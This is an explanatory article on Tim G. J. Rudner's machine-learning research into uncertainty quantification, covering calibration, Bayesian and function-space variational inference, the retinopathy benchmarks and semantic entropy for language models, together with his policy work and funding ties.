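# Tim G. J. Rudner on uncertainty in machine learning and on explaining AI safety to policymakers

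## Who Tim Rudner is and what it means for a model to know its limits

Tim G. J. Rudner is a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto. Most of his technical work concerns neural networks, programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, called parameters. He develops methods for uncertainty quantification, or estimating how likely a model's prediction is to be wrong. He also writes about AI safety for policymakers, mainly in five briefs with Helen Toner for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Both his technical work and his policy writing address how a system can signal that it is likely to be wrong, and do so reliably enough for people to act on the signal.

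### Career, funding and commercial interest

According to his Rhodes House alumni biography, *Tim G. J. Rudner*, Rudner studied applied mathematics and economics at Yale and went to Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar for Germany, elected in 2016. He took a master's degree in applied statistics there and then a doctorate in computer science. His profile at OATML, his Oxford research group, is also titled *Tim G. J. Rudner*; it dates the doctorate to 2017–2024 and lists Yarin Gal and Yee Whye Teh as his supervisors. His papers from those years range from mapping flooded buildings in satellite images to a benchmark for eye-disease classifiers. He began his policy work while still a student. According to OATML news items, he joined two OECD working groups on AI as an invited expert in October 2020 and released a series of papers on AI safety for non-experts in March 2021.

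He then became an assistant professor and faculty fellow at New York University before moving to the University of Toronto, where he is now an assistant professor of statistical sciences (University of Toronto, *Tim G. J. Rudner*). He is also a faculty member at the Vector Institute, one of Canada's three national AI institutes, and an AI Fellow at CSET, and he has affiliations with Cambridge, Oxford and Harvard. In May 2026 he became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, which comes with long-term research funding. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists him among 42 new and renewed chairs who share the $24 million.

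CSET, which publishes Rudner's briefs, has also funded some of his research. On his homepage, Rudner reports a $700,000 Foundational Research Grant in June 2024 for work on the trustworthiness of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The grants of that name are a CSET program, and CSET's *Foundational Research Grants* lists Rudner, then at New York University, as a grantee for work on quantifying uncertainty in language models, but gives no amounts. Toner, his co-author, directed the program at the time and has since been appointed to lead CSET. Her author note in the fifth brief, Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, gives her title as director of strategy and foundational research grants. That brief came out in the same month as the grant.

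Rudner also has a commercial interest in this subject. He is chief scientist at Vijil, a company that former Amazon Web Services executives founded in 2023 and that sells trust software for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on an organization's behalf. According to SiliconANGLE's *AI trust startup Vijil raises $6M*, the product runs automated tests on a customer's agent, scores it for reliability, security and safety, among other things, and adds protective layers that detect malicious prompts and unsafe responses. Rudner's homepage dates his appointment to October 2025, after the five briefs with Toner. His role is relevant to weighing what he has argued since then about the need for tools that catch failing AI agents, because his company sells such tools.

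### Calibration

Rudner and Toner describe the goal as systems that "know what they don't know," a figure of speech that doesn't imply self-awareness. The system needs to attach a number to each output that tends to be low when the output is wrong. A chatbot could display the number beside its answer, and a self-driving car could sound an alarm when the number drops. They illustrate the problem with an exchange in which ChatGPT, soon after its release in November 2022, named the peregrine falcon as the fastest marine mammal, switched to the sailfish, and then switched back.

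The usual standard for judging such a number is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and accuracy. Suppose a classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) assigns an 80% chance of disease to each of 100 patients based on their eye scans. If 80 of them turn out to have the disease, the classifier is calibrated at that level of confidence. If only 60 do, it is overconfident, and a doctor who took the figure at face value would expect 20 cases that do not exist. If 95 do, it is underconfident. Small gaps can arise by chance. With a true rate of 80%, the count has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 4, so 77 or 84 cases would be unremarkable, while 60 or 95 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

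Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. One patient either has the disease or does not, so a single outcome can't show that 80% was the right figure. To be useful, estimates also have to distinguish between patients. If one in five patients at a clinic has the disease, a program that prints "20%" for every scan is perfectly calibrated there but gives the doctor no information about any particular patient. Rudner and Toner compare a scan with a 0.1% chance of disease and one with a 30% chance. A classifier would label neither as likely diseased, but a doctor would probably order further tests only for the second.

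Separating cases well also makes selective prediction possible, in which a model answers when it is confident and refers the other cases to a human. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a set of lecture slides (Dietterich, 2024), lists this first among the goals. The classifier abstains on some inputs so that its accuracy on the rest stays high.

### Why a classifier cannot answer "none of the above"

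An ordinary classifier already prints a percentage for each category, so it may seem that the problem is solved. It isn't, and the reason lies partly in the arithmetic. For each category *k* the network computes a raw score *z*, which can be any number. A standard final step, the softmax function, turns the raw scores into percentages:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Dividing by the total makes the results sum to one. Rudner and Toner use the example of a zip code reader that sorts handwritten digits into ten categories and is then given an image of a squashed bug. Suppose the bug produces a raw score of 4 for the digit 8 and 0 for each of the other nine digits. The reader then reports an 8 with about 86% confidence. If the raw scores are instead −10 for the 8 and −14 for everything else, the image scores badly on every digit, but the reported confidence is still 86% because it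 depends only on the differences between raw scores. The closest the reader can come to "none of the above" is 10% for every digit, and ordinary training doesn't teach it to give that result for bugs.

Adding an eleventh category for everything that isn't a digit would require training examples that represent that whole range, which Rudner and Toner say developers typically don't have.

A second difficulty affects real digits too. Training rewards a network mainly for ranking the right category first. It also discourages confident errors somewhat, but only on the training data, and Rudner and Toner conclude that there is no particular reason to trust an output scored at 99.9% more than one scored at 95%.

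### Uncertainty that data can reduce and uncertainty that it cannot

A single percentage also doesn't show where the doubt comes from. If a coin has an unknown bias, the next flip is uncertain for two reasons. Nobody knows the bias, and even if they did, the result would still depend on chance. Flipping the coin many times removes the first source of uncertainty but not the second. Researchers call the reducible uncertainty epistemic and the irreducible uncertainty aleatoric, terms that appear in the title of the survey *From Aleatoric to Epistemic* (2025).

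The split can be exact. Write θ for the coin's chance of landing heads, and score the next flip *y* as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Then

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \mathrm{Var}(\theta) + \mathbb{E}[\theta(1-\theta)]$$

where Var(θ) measures ignorance about the bias and the last term is the average randomness of the flip itself. Starting from the assumption that every bias is equally likely, the figures develop like this:

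| Flips so far | Estimated chance of heads | Reducible part | Irreducible part |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 10, of which 7 heads | 0.67 | 0.017 | 0.205 |
| 1,000, of which 700 heads | 0.70 | 0.0002 | 0.210 |

After 1,000 flips the reducible part has almost gone, and the next flip is about as hard to call as ever.

The same distinction applies to eye scans. If two patients have identical-looking scans and only one of them is ill, more scans of that type won't show which one, though a different test might. If the classifier does badly on a rare condition because its training data included only six examples, more examples should help. The distinction matters for safety because the two cases call for different responses, and a percentage alone isn't enough to distinguish them. For example, someone could give a 50% chance of heads both for a coin that 1,000 flips have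 shown to be fair and for a coin that nobody has ever flipped.

### Distribution shift

Reducible uncertainty should rise when the data a model receives in use differs from its training data, which is called distribution shift. Rudner and Toner give the example of a self-driving car that learned to drive in San Francisco and then spends a snowy winter in Boston. In a talk abstract for the Simons Foundation's *Machine Learning at the Flatiron Institute Seminar*, Rudner warns that models that do well in controlled environments "can fail catastrophically when exposed to unexpected conditions."

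The car's engineers can prepare for snow by collecting snowy data if they think of it beforehand, but they can't prepare this way for shifts that nobody anticipates. A classifier trained to report doubt about blurred or corrupted eye scans may still fail, with high confidence, at a hospital that uses a different make of scanner. Good calibration on laboratory data doesn't guarantee good calibration on that hospital's scans. More testing can't fully solve the problem, because testers need data from a shift to check a model's uncertainty under it, and by then they have already anticipated the shift. Rudner and Toner acknowledge that nobody can verify in advance that a system will correctly estimate its chances of being right in conditions nobody has tested.

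One family of methods, conformal prediction, does come with a guarantee. It outputs a range instead of a single value, and can guarantee, for example, that 95 out of 100 forecast ranges will contain the day's actual maximum temperature. But the standard guarantee assumes there is no distribution shift, meaning that the data in use come from the same source as the training data, and that is when a warning is least needed.

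### Bayesian neural networks

Much of Rudner's own research takes another route, Bayesian inference, and the coin has already shown how it works. The assumption that every bias was equally likely is a prior, a probability distribution over possible models before seeing the data. The narrower distribution after 1,000 flips is a posterior, the same thing after seeing the data. Bayes' rule leads from one to the other:

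$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\,p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

Here *D* is the data, *p*(θ) is the prior and *p*(θ | *D*) is the posterior. The term *p*(*D* | θ) is the probability of the data if θ were the true value. A value of θ gains probability if it made the observed flips likely and loses it if it made them unlikely.

A Bayesian neural network applies Bayes' rule to a network's parameters, so that each parameter has a probability distribution instead of a single value. To make a prediction, one draws many sets of parameters from the posterior, runs the input through each resulting network and averages the results. On familiar inputs the networks' predictions should mostly agree, because the data have ruled out networks that don't fit. On unfamiliar inputs the predictions can disagree, and the amount of disagreement in principle measures reducible uncertainty, which a softmax percentage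 does not.

In practice nobody can compute the posterior. The denominator *p*(*D*) requires a sum over every possible setting of the parameters. Trying ten values for a coin's single parameter takes ten calculations, but trying ten values for each of a million parameters takes 10 to the power of 1,000,000. Algebra can't replace the sum either, because the posterior over a deep network's parameters has no closed-form expression, as RBC Borealis' teaching article *Bayesian neural networks* notes.

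Variational inference, the approximation that Rudner uses most, replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. A common choice is to give every parameter its own bell curve, independent of the others, so that training has to find only a center and a width for each. "Closest" usually refers to the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another:

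$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p) = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log \frac{q(\theta)}{p(\theta)}\right]$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. It depends on their order, so it is not a distance in the everyday sense. The divergence from a fair coin to one that lands heads 80% of the time is about 0.22, and in the other direction it is about 0.19.

It may seem odd that anyone can minimize the divergence from a posterior that nobody can compute. A rearrangement of Bayes' rule makes it possible. Minimizing that divergence is equivalent to maximizing

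$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(D \mid \theta)] - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p(\theta))$$

in which the troublesome *p*(*D*) no longer appears. The left-hand term rewards parameters that fit the data. The right-hand term penalizes straying from the prior.

Rudner and Toner say that exact Bayesian inference would represent a model's uncertainty accurately, but that approximate inference doesn't guarantee this. Even exact inference would need a sensible prior and a suitable model. They think the best researchers can do for now is build models whose uncertainty estimates hold up on carefully designed tests. The approximation is also often too narrow, because the divergence, taken in its usual order, penalizes including parameter values that the posterior all but excludes much more than it penalizes omitting values that the posterior allows. The sampled networks then disagree too little, which makes the model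 over-confident.

It is also hard to choose a prior over a network's parameters that reflects meaningful knowledge about the problem. An eye doctor can say that a classifier should be unsure about a photograph of a cat, but nobody can say what that implies for the network's four-millionth parameter. Rudner, Chen and colleagues identify this drawback in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* and instead put the prior on the functions that the network computes.

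## Putting probabilities on functions instead of parameters

The usual prior for a Bayesian neural network gives each parameter its own bell curve centered on zero. Researchers choose it mostly because it keeps the computation easy, but they can learn very little from it about what the network will predict. Swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, changes the parameters but not the predictions. In other cases, a tiny change in the parameters can change the predictions a lot.

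Function space is the set of input-output functions that a network can represent. A prior over these functions can directly express a wish like the eye doctor's about the photograph of a cat. Rudner had already worked with such priors in *Inter-domain Deep Gaussian Processes* (2020), written with Dino Sejdinovic and Yarin Gal, which stacked Gaussian processes in layers. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of inputs follow a joint bell curve.

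### The objective

In *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Rudner and colleagues keep the two-part objective of ordinary variational inference but change what the penalty compares. Training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log p(y_D \mid f(X_D;\theta))] - \mathrm{KL}(q_f \,\|\, p_f)$$

where *X*_D and *y*_D are the training inputs and labels. Drawing parameters from the approximate posterior *q* and running the network with them gives a random function, and *q*_f is the distribution of that function. The prior over parameters gives *p*_f in the same way. The left-hand term rewards fitting the data, as before. The right-hand term now penalizes predictions that stray from the prior's predictions, regardless of which parameters produce them.

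A model with two parameters shows the difference. Let *f*(*x*) = (*a* + *b*)*x*, so that only the sum of *a* and *b* affects the predictions. The prior gives each of them a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose training has reached a mean of 1 for *a* and −1 for *b*, each with a variance of 0.25. The KL divergence from a bell curve with mean μ and variance *s*² to the prior is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(s^2 + \mu^2 - 1 - \ln s^2\right)$$

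which comes to 0.82 for each parameter and 1.64 for both. Now compare the functions. The slope *a* + *b* has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5 under the approximate posterior, and a mean of 0 and a variance of 2 under the prior. The divergence between those two distributions is only 0.32. Of the 1.64 in parameter space, 1.0 is a charge for moving the two means away from zero, although the two moves cancel and don't affect the average prediction at all.

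When two distributions over parameters pass through the same network, the divergence between the resulting distributions over functions can't exceed the divergence between the original two. This follows from the data processing inequality, which implies that applying the same function to two random quantities can't make them easier to tell apart.

### Making the penalty computable

Nobody can calculate *q*_f exactly for a real network, because the outputs depend on the parameters in a complicated, nonlinear way. Rudner and colleagues replace the network, for the purpose of the penalty, with a straight-line approximation around the mean parameters *m*:

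$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;m) + J(x)(\theta - m)$$

The Jacobian *J* lists how much each output changes per unit change in each parameter. A linear function of bell-curve variables also follows a bell curve, so the approximate outputs at a set of inputs *X* have the distribution

$$\mathcal{N}\left(f(X;m),\; J S J^\top\right)$$

where *S* is the covariance matrix of the parameters. They do this once for the posterior, around its mean, and once for the prior, around the prior's own mean. The penalty then has a closed formula.

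In the two-parameter model, *J* is (*x*, *x*) and *S* has 0.25 in both diagonal places, so *JSJ*ᵀ is 0.5*x*². At *x* = 3 the prediction has a variance of 4.5, compared with 18 under the prior. These figures are exact because the model is linear in *a* and *b*. If the model multiplied its parameters instead, with *f*(*x*) = *abx*, the approximation would give a variance of 0.5 at *x* = 1, but the true variance would be 0.5625. With parameter variances of 0.01 instead of 0.25, the two figures would be 0.02 and 0.0201. The approximation therefore works best when the parameter variances are small. For large networks, Rudner and colleagues save computation by applying the full formula only to the final layer and using a single random draw for the earlier layers.

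The other difficulty is that a function has values at infinitely many inputs. Sun, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Functional Variational Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) that the divergence between two random functions equals the largest divergence (strictly, the supremum) between their values on any finite set of inputs. Searching all such sets is infeasible, so at each training step Rudner and colleagues draw some sets of context points, compute the divergence on each and keep the largest. They call this estimator "crude", and it can underestimate the true divergence but not overestimate it. In the two-parameter model, any input except zero gives the full divergence of 0.32, while zero gives no divergence because every line passes through the origin. With images, there is no similarly easy choice of input, and the penalty has little effect on the network's behavior far from every context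 point.

The user therefore chooses where to place the context points and what the prior should favor there. For classifiers, Rudner and colleagues pick a prior that is highly uncertain at the context points. They use the straight-line approximation only during training, and to make a prediction they draw parameters and run the real network.

### How well it separates familiar from unfamiliar images

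Rudner and colleagues trained classifiers on FashionMNIST, a set of small grayscale pictures of clothing, and on CIFAR-10, a set of color photographs of animals and vehicles. They then tested whether the models were more uncertain about unfamiliar images, using handwritten digits for the clothing models and photographed house numbers for the others. In the table, "separation" is the probability that a model is more uncertain about a randomly chosen unfamiliar image than about a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing would score 50%. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A deep ensemble averages the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different random starting parameters.

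| Method | Clothing: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation | Photographs: accuracy | Calibration error | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.7% | 3.7% | 87.0% | 93.2% | 4.3% | 94.7% |
| Variational inference over parameters | 91.0% | 3.8% | 93.1% | 90.0% | 4.0% | 92.1% |
| Function space, single-color context images | 93.1% | 1.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% | 3.4% | 94.8% |
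| Function space, related context images | 93.5% | 1.0% | 99.8% | 93.6% | 2.6% | 98.1% |
| Deep ensemble | 92.5% | 1.9% | 89.2% | 95.1% | 1.9% | 98.0% |

The results depend heavily on the choice of context points. On the photographs, single-color context images separated the house numbers no better than ordinary training did, while images from CIFAR-100, a set of photographs from 100 other categories, improved the separation. On the clothing task, the related images were Japanese handwriting, so the 99.8% partly shows that a network can learn from one type of handwriting to be unsure about another. The photograph result is better evidence, since none of CIFAR-100's categories is a house number. But the deep ensemble did equally well there without context images, though it required training several networks.

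### When the divergence is infinite

Burt, Ober and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Variational Inference in Function-Space*, raised a more basic objection by proving that the divergence is infinite if the prior is a standard Gaussian process and the approximate posterior is a neural network. A network with a million parameters can only produce functions that lie on a surface of at most a million dimensions, inside a space with infinitely many. The Gaussian process gives that whole surface a probability of zero, just as a dart thrown at random has no chance of landing exactly on a line drawn across the board. The divergence contains the logarithm of *q* divided by *p*, which becomes infinite when *p* is zero. Burt and colleagues proved the same for two networks with a single hidden layer of different widths. A divergence that is infinite for every candidate is useless for training because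 it can't show which candidate is better.

Rudner and colleagues reply that their prior and posterior over functions both come from passing distributions over parameters through the same network. The divergence between the prior and posterior over functions therefore can't exceed the divergence between those over parameters, which is finite. Burt and colleagues had derived this exception themselves. I think the reply is mathematically sound, but it has a drawback.

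Cinquin and Bamler (2024), in *Well-Defined Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks via Regularized KL-Divergence*, point out that a prior over functions derived from a prior over parameters is just as hard to specify as the parameter prior. An oceanographer can write the physics of fluid motion into a Gaussian process but not into a network's weights. Cinquin and Bamler keep Rudner's linearized network but add a small constant to the covariance matrices, which makes the divergence finite for Gaussian process priors too. They compared the methods on currents in the Gulf of Mexico, using 20 velocity readings from drifting buoys. Their method had an average log-likelihood of −6.6 on test data, compared with −22.7 for Rudner's (higher is better). A plain Gaussian process without a network scored −0.5, so using a network worsened the predictions when the physical knowledge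 was this good.

Cinquin and Bamler also found that rounding errors can destabilize Rudner's version, even though its divergence is finite in theory. In the two-parameter model, for example, with context points at *x* = 1 and *x* = 2, the prediction at one point determines the prediction at the other, so the covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and the formula for the divergence can't be used. The usual fix is to add a little artificial noise.

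Rudner's method looked weaker in their rerun of the clothing task than in the original. With Japanese handwriting as context, it distinguished familiar from foreign images with 78% accuracy, against 80.5% for variational inference over parameters and 99.7% for their own method. They were promoting a rival method, and accuracy is a different measure from the separation score above, but the contrast with the original 99.8% still suggests that the success of Rudner's method depends heavily on how one sets up the prior and the training. In *Hi-fi functional priors by learning activations*, Sendera, Sorkhei and Kuśmierczyk (2025) still describe imposing such priors on Bayesian networks as challenging, and try to make it easier by letting the network learn the formula that each of its units applies.

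### Accurate inference can also fail

Better approximations would not remove every problem. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues used a very computationally intensive sampling method to get close to the true posterior. The resulting networks could be much less accurate than ordinary ones under covariate shift, where the inputs change but their relation to the labels doesn't.

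Their explanation is easiest to see with handwritten digits. The corner pixels are black in every training image, so the weights attached to them always multiply zero, and the data carry no information about those weights. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks them to zero. A Bayesian network leaves them spread out as widely as the prior, as Bayes' rule requires. When noise brightens the corners of a new image, these random weights affect the prediction.

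Priors built from data address part of this problem. Izmailov and colleagues themselves proposed one that is narrow in the directions where the training inputs hardly vary. Context points could also help, because including noisy images among them would make the penalty depend on the corner weights. But Rudner's prior favors uncertain predictions at those points, and a network's predictions can be suitably uncertain on a noisy image without being any more accurate.

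The results fit that reading. On corrupted photographs, the function-space method of Rudner and colleagues reached 81.2% accuracy against 78.9% for ordinary training, but the latter figure has a standard error of 1.4 points. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, then tried a simpler method that trains one ordinary network with the penalty

$$\frac{\tau_f}{2}\sum_k f_k(\hat{x})^\top K^{-1} f_k(\hat{x}) + \frac{\tau_\theta}{2}\|\theta\|^2$$

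Here *f*ₖ(x̂) lists the raw scores for category *k* at the context points, *K* measures how similar those points are according to a reference network, and the two τ values set the strength of each part. The left-hand part pulls the raw scores toward zero, and equal scores become equal percentages, which is the closest a classifier can get to "none of the above". On corrupted photographs, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training, but the network was better at selective prediction, which means picking out the cases to refer to a human.

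This version also works when developers adapt a network someone else has trained, which is now the normal way to build a classifier. With a network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, it cut calibration error on CIFAR-10 from 3.2% to 1.3% and left accuracy at 96.2%. In a 2025 paper at AISTATS, a conference on statistics and machine learning, Rudner and co-authors built on this with uncertainty-aware priors for fine-tuning vision and language models. These priors favor parameters whose predictions are uncertain on data unlike the fine-tuning set.

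A prior can encode other preferences too. Suppose one group makes up 95% of patients, and a classifier is right for 97% of that group and 60% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is about 95%, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 60%. In *Mind the GAP*, Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024) designed group-aware priors that favor parameters that stay accurate when the mix of groups changes. The method needs group labels for only a small set of examples, and they report state-of-the-art performance even when retraining only the final layer of an existing network.

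### Learning one task after another

Networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. One remedy, based on Bayes' rule, is to use the posterior from one task as the prior for the next. Rudner, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2022) apply this to functions in *Continual Learning via Sequential Function-Space Variational Inference*. The parameters can change by any amount, as long as the predictions at context points from earlier tasks stay close to what they were.

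In one test, the network learns the ten handwritten digits one pair at a time, then has to classify digits without being told which pair they come from. The method reached 92.9% accuracy, while two earlier methods, one working on parameters and one on functions, reached 32.1% and 35.3%. On a harder sequence of 50 alphabets, the lead was smaller, at 83.3% against 81.5%.

Much of this memory depends on the stored examples. With one stored image per digit, accuracy on the five pairs fell to 51.4%, and with none it fell to 20.2%, about what a network would score if it could classify only the last pair. The method did well without stored examples when the network was given the task each image belonged to. A hospital that isn't allowed to keep old patients' scans would lose much of the benefit if it couldn't give the network that information.

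### The most likely function

If functions are what matter, it seems natural to look for the single most probable function instead of the most probable parameters. Qiu, Rudner and colleagues (2023), in *Should We Learn Most Likely Functions or Parameters?*, found that this goes wrong in an interesting way. Converting a probability density over parameters into one over functions adds a correction to the training objective:

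$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\det \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[J(x)^\top J(x)\right]$$

The correction favors parameter values where small changes barely affect the predictions. That is often desirable, and in a synthetic problem where the model's assumptions were exactly right, it reduced overfitting and test error. But if some small change has no effect on the predictions, the determinant is zero and the density is infinite. In the two-parameter model this happens everywhere, because raising *a* and lowering *b* by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. In a typical neural network it happens wherever two interchangeable units have identical weights, so almost every network has functions that count as "most likely" regardless of the data.

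Qiu and colleagues fix this by adding a small constant inside the determinant, and derive an approximation that needs little compute and penalizes how much the outputs change when the parameters are shifted slightly at random. It lowered the error on seven of eight small regression datasets. On images, accuracy was about the same and calibration was often somewhat better. The exact method did badly when the model assumed far more noise than the data contained. They conclude that working with functions helps most when the prior is well motivated, which is rarely the case for photographs.

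### Robots and molecules

An overconfident prior can also do harm outside classification. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2021), Rudner, Lu and colleagues studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error while a KL penalty keeps them close to a reference policy, a rule for choosing actions that imitates an expert. When the reference policy is a neural network, its range of plausible actions can shrink in situations the expert never demonstrated, where it should widen. The penalty includes the squared distance between the two policies' average actions, divided by twice the reference policy's variance. A distance of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the penalty when the reference policy's standard deviation is 0.5, but 1,250 when it is 0.01. Penalties that large make learning slow and unstable. The team fixed the problem by using a Gaussian process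 as the reference policy, so that uncertainty grows away from the demonstrations. Their approach outperformed existing methods on walking and hand-manipulation tasks.

Drug discovery suits these methods because chemists have few labeled molecules, many unlabeled ones, and want to find compounds unlike those they have already tested. Klarner, Rudner and colleagues used unlabeled drug-like molecules as context points in *Drug Discovery under Covariate Shift with Domain-Informed Prior Distributions over Functions* (2023), and improved both accuracy and calibration on unfamiliar compounds. Their *Context-Guided Diffusion for Out-of-Distribution Molecular and Protein Design* (2024) applies the idea to models that generate new molecules and proteins. A second model steers the generator toward useful properties, and training that model to be uncertain about designs unlike its labeled data keeps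 it from confidently steering the generator toward them. Other groups have adopted function-space priors for similar work. *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) pretrains part of its model on random functions from a reference process, which gives the model a sensible prior about molecules before it is trained on any measurements.

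## Testing uncertainty estimates, from eye scans to language models

Telling house numbers from animals is a fairly easy test for a model because the images look nothing alike. In a hospital, unfamiliar images look much like familiar ones. Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks*, built a more realistic test from retina scans. They trained models on 35,126 scans from EyePACS, a US collection. Medical experts had graded each scan from 0 (no disease) to 4 (the most advanced stage) for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. The models had to decide whether a scan was grade 2 or above, the point at which international guidelines recommend referral to an eye specialist.

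The benchmark includes two distribution shifts. The first is a change of country, with 2,929 test scans from APTOS, an Indian collection that has different patients and equipment and noisier images. The second is a change in severity, where the models train only on scans up to grade 2 and then have to classify 3,524 scans at grades 3 and 4.

Band and colleagues score the models by selective prediction at every referral rate. The scans a model is most uncertain about go to an imaginary doctor, and the model is scored on the rest. If the uncertainty estimates are good, that score should rise as the doctor takes more scans.

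### A warning signal that failed in India

The table shows results for the change of country. AUC is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher disease score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 50%. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same scan through a network several times, switching off random parts of the network each time, and averages the results.

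| Method | US: AUC | India: AUC | India: AUC after referring 70% | India: accuracy | India: accuracy after referring 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 92.2% | 55.4% | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| Variational inference over parameters | 83.3% | 91.4% | 93.0% | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Function space | 88.5% | 94.1% | 77.2% | 87.6% | 89.8% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 91.4% | 94.0% | 65.3% | 86.8% | 88.2% |
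| Deep ensemble of three | 90.3% | 94.2% | 67.4% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Three variational networks | 85.4% | 93.2% | 94.2% | 87.0% | 94.0% |

Without referrals, every model in the table has a higher AUC in India than in the US. Nearly all of them also meet the British National Health Service's minimum standard on the Indian scans, while only the dropout models meet it on the US scans. A hospital that checked only these figures would miss that most of the uncertainty estimates transfer poorly to the Indian scans. After 70% of those scans are referred to a doctor, the ordinary network gets about 128 of the remaining 879 wrong, compared with about 121 if the referrals were random. With the three variational networks, about 53 errors remain, compared with 114 for random referral.

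So the method with the lowest AUC in the US had some of the best uncertainty estimates in India. That isn't a good reason to choose it, because the methods ranked differently under the change of severity. In that test, Monte Carlo dropout reached 100% accuracy once about half the cases were referred to a doctor, while the ordinary network needed a referral rate almost 20 points higher. The other variational methods did worse than the ordinary network. Variational inference over parameters, which had held up in India, confidently missed some severe cases, so a doctor would never see those errors. A hospital can't infer from one shift which method will work under another, and would need labeled scans from its own patients to find out.

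### Whether large models need Bayesian methods

Rudner also worked on two other projects that widened the range of tests. *Plex* (2022) counted a model as reliable if it did well at estimating uncertainty, generalizing to new data and adapting from a few examples. It extended pretrained vision and language models with uncertainty methods and found that reliability improved with scale.

*A Study of Bayesian Neural Network Surrogates for Bayesian Optimization* (2023) tested uncertainty estimates that are used to choose experiments. In Bayesian optimization, a fast model called a surrogate predicts the results of expensive experiments, and its uncertainty helps determine which one to run next. When there were many variables to tune, a prior derived from a network's architecture was valuable, but letting the network learn its own features helped less. The most useful version was an infinitely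 wide network, which is mathematically a Gaussian process.

In a 2024 position paper, *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues, including Rudner, argued that deep learning research concentrates on accuracy on large image and language datasets and neglects uncertainty, continual learning and scientific data, where Bayesian methods have advantages. They acknowledged the obstacles to using these methods and proposed combining them with large pretrained models.

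The main objection to Bayesian methods is the computation they require, which *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) describes as often significant. *Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024), a thesis, observes that ordinary training scales to big networks and datasets but Bayesian inference does not, and tries to close that gap. Simpler methods also did better on the US eye scans. A deep ensemble of three ordinary networks had a higher AUC than a single function-space network, and Monte Carlo dropout, with only one network, had a higher AUC than either.

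An ensemble requires training several models, though, so it is also impractical for the largest language models. Most of Rudner's research on language models therefore starts with a trained model and estimates uncertainty from its answers or internal state. CSET's grant program supported at least three of the papers described below, and two of them list Vijil as one of his affiliations.

### Counting meanings instead of wordings

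A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole answer, but that number mixes doubt about the facts with doubt about the phrasing. Suppose a model answers a question ten times in ten different wordings, of which seven mean Paris and three mean Lyon. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

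$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Treating each wording as a separate answer with probability 0.1 gives an entropy of 2.30 nats, the highest possible for ten answers. Grouping the answers by meaning gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.61 nats. If all ten had meant Paris, the entropy by meaning would be zero, while the entropy by wording would still be 2.30 nats.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced this measure, semantic entropy, in 2023. A second model groups the answers by checking whether they imply each other. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) write that later researchers mostly tested whether semantic entropy was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, and neglected calibration. They tested both on three models with seven or eight billion parameters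 and found that a single setting makes a large difference.

That setting is the temperature, a number that divides the raw scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. If the model favors Paris over Lyon by 70% to 30% on a single token, a temperature of 0.5 squares the odds and raises Paris to 84%, while a temperature of 2 lowers it to 60%. Earlier work fixed the temperature at 0.5 or 1, but Lamb and colleagues fitted it to questions with known answers. The table shows how often semantic entropy was higher for a random wrong answer than for a random right one. These results are for the model Qwen-2.5-7B and use ten answers per question, with each meaning weighted by the number of answers that expressed it.

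| Temperature | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1 | 76.6% | 69.3% | 56.9% |
| Fixed at 0.5 | 83.4% | 74.9% | 66.6% |
| Fitted separately for each token | 84.3% | 75.9% | 57.9% |
| One fitted value | 85.3% | 76.9% | 78.0% |

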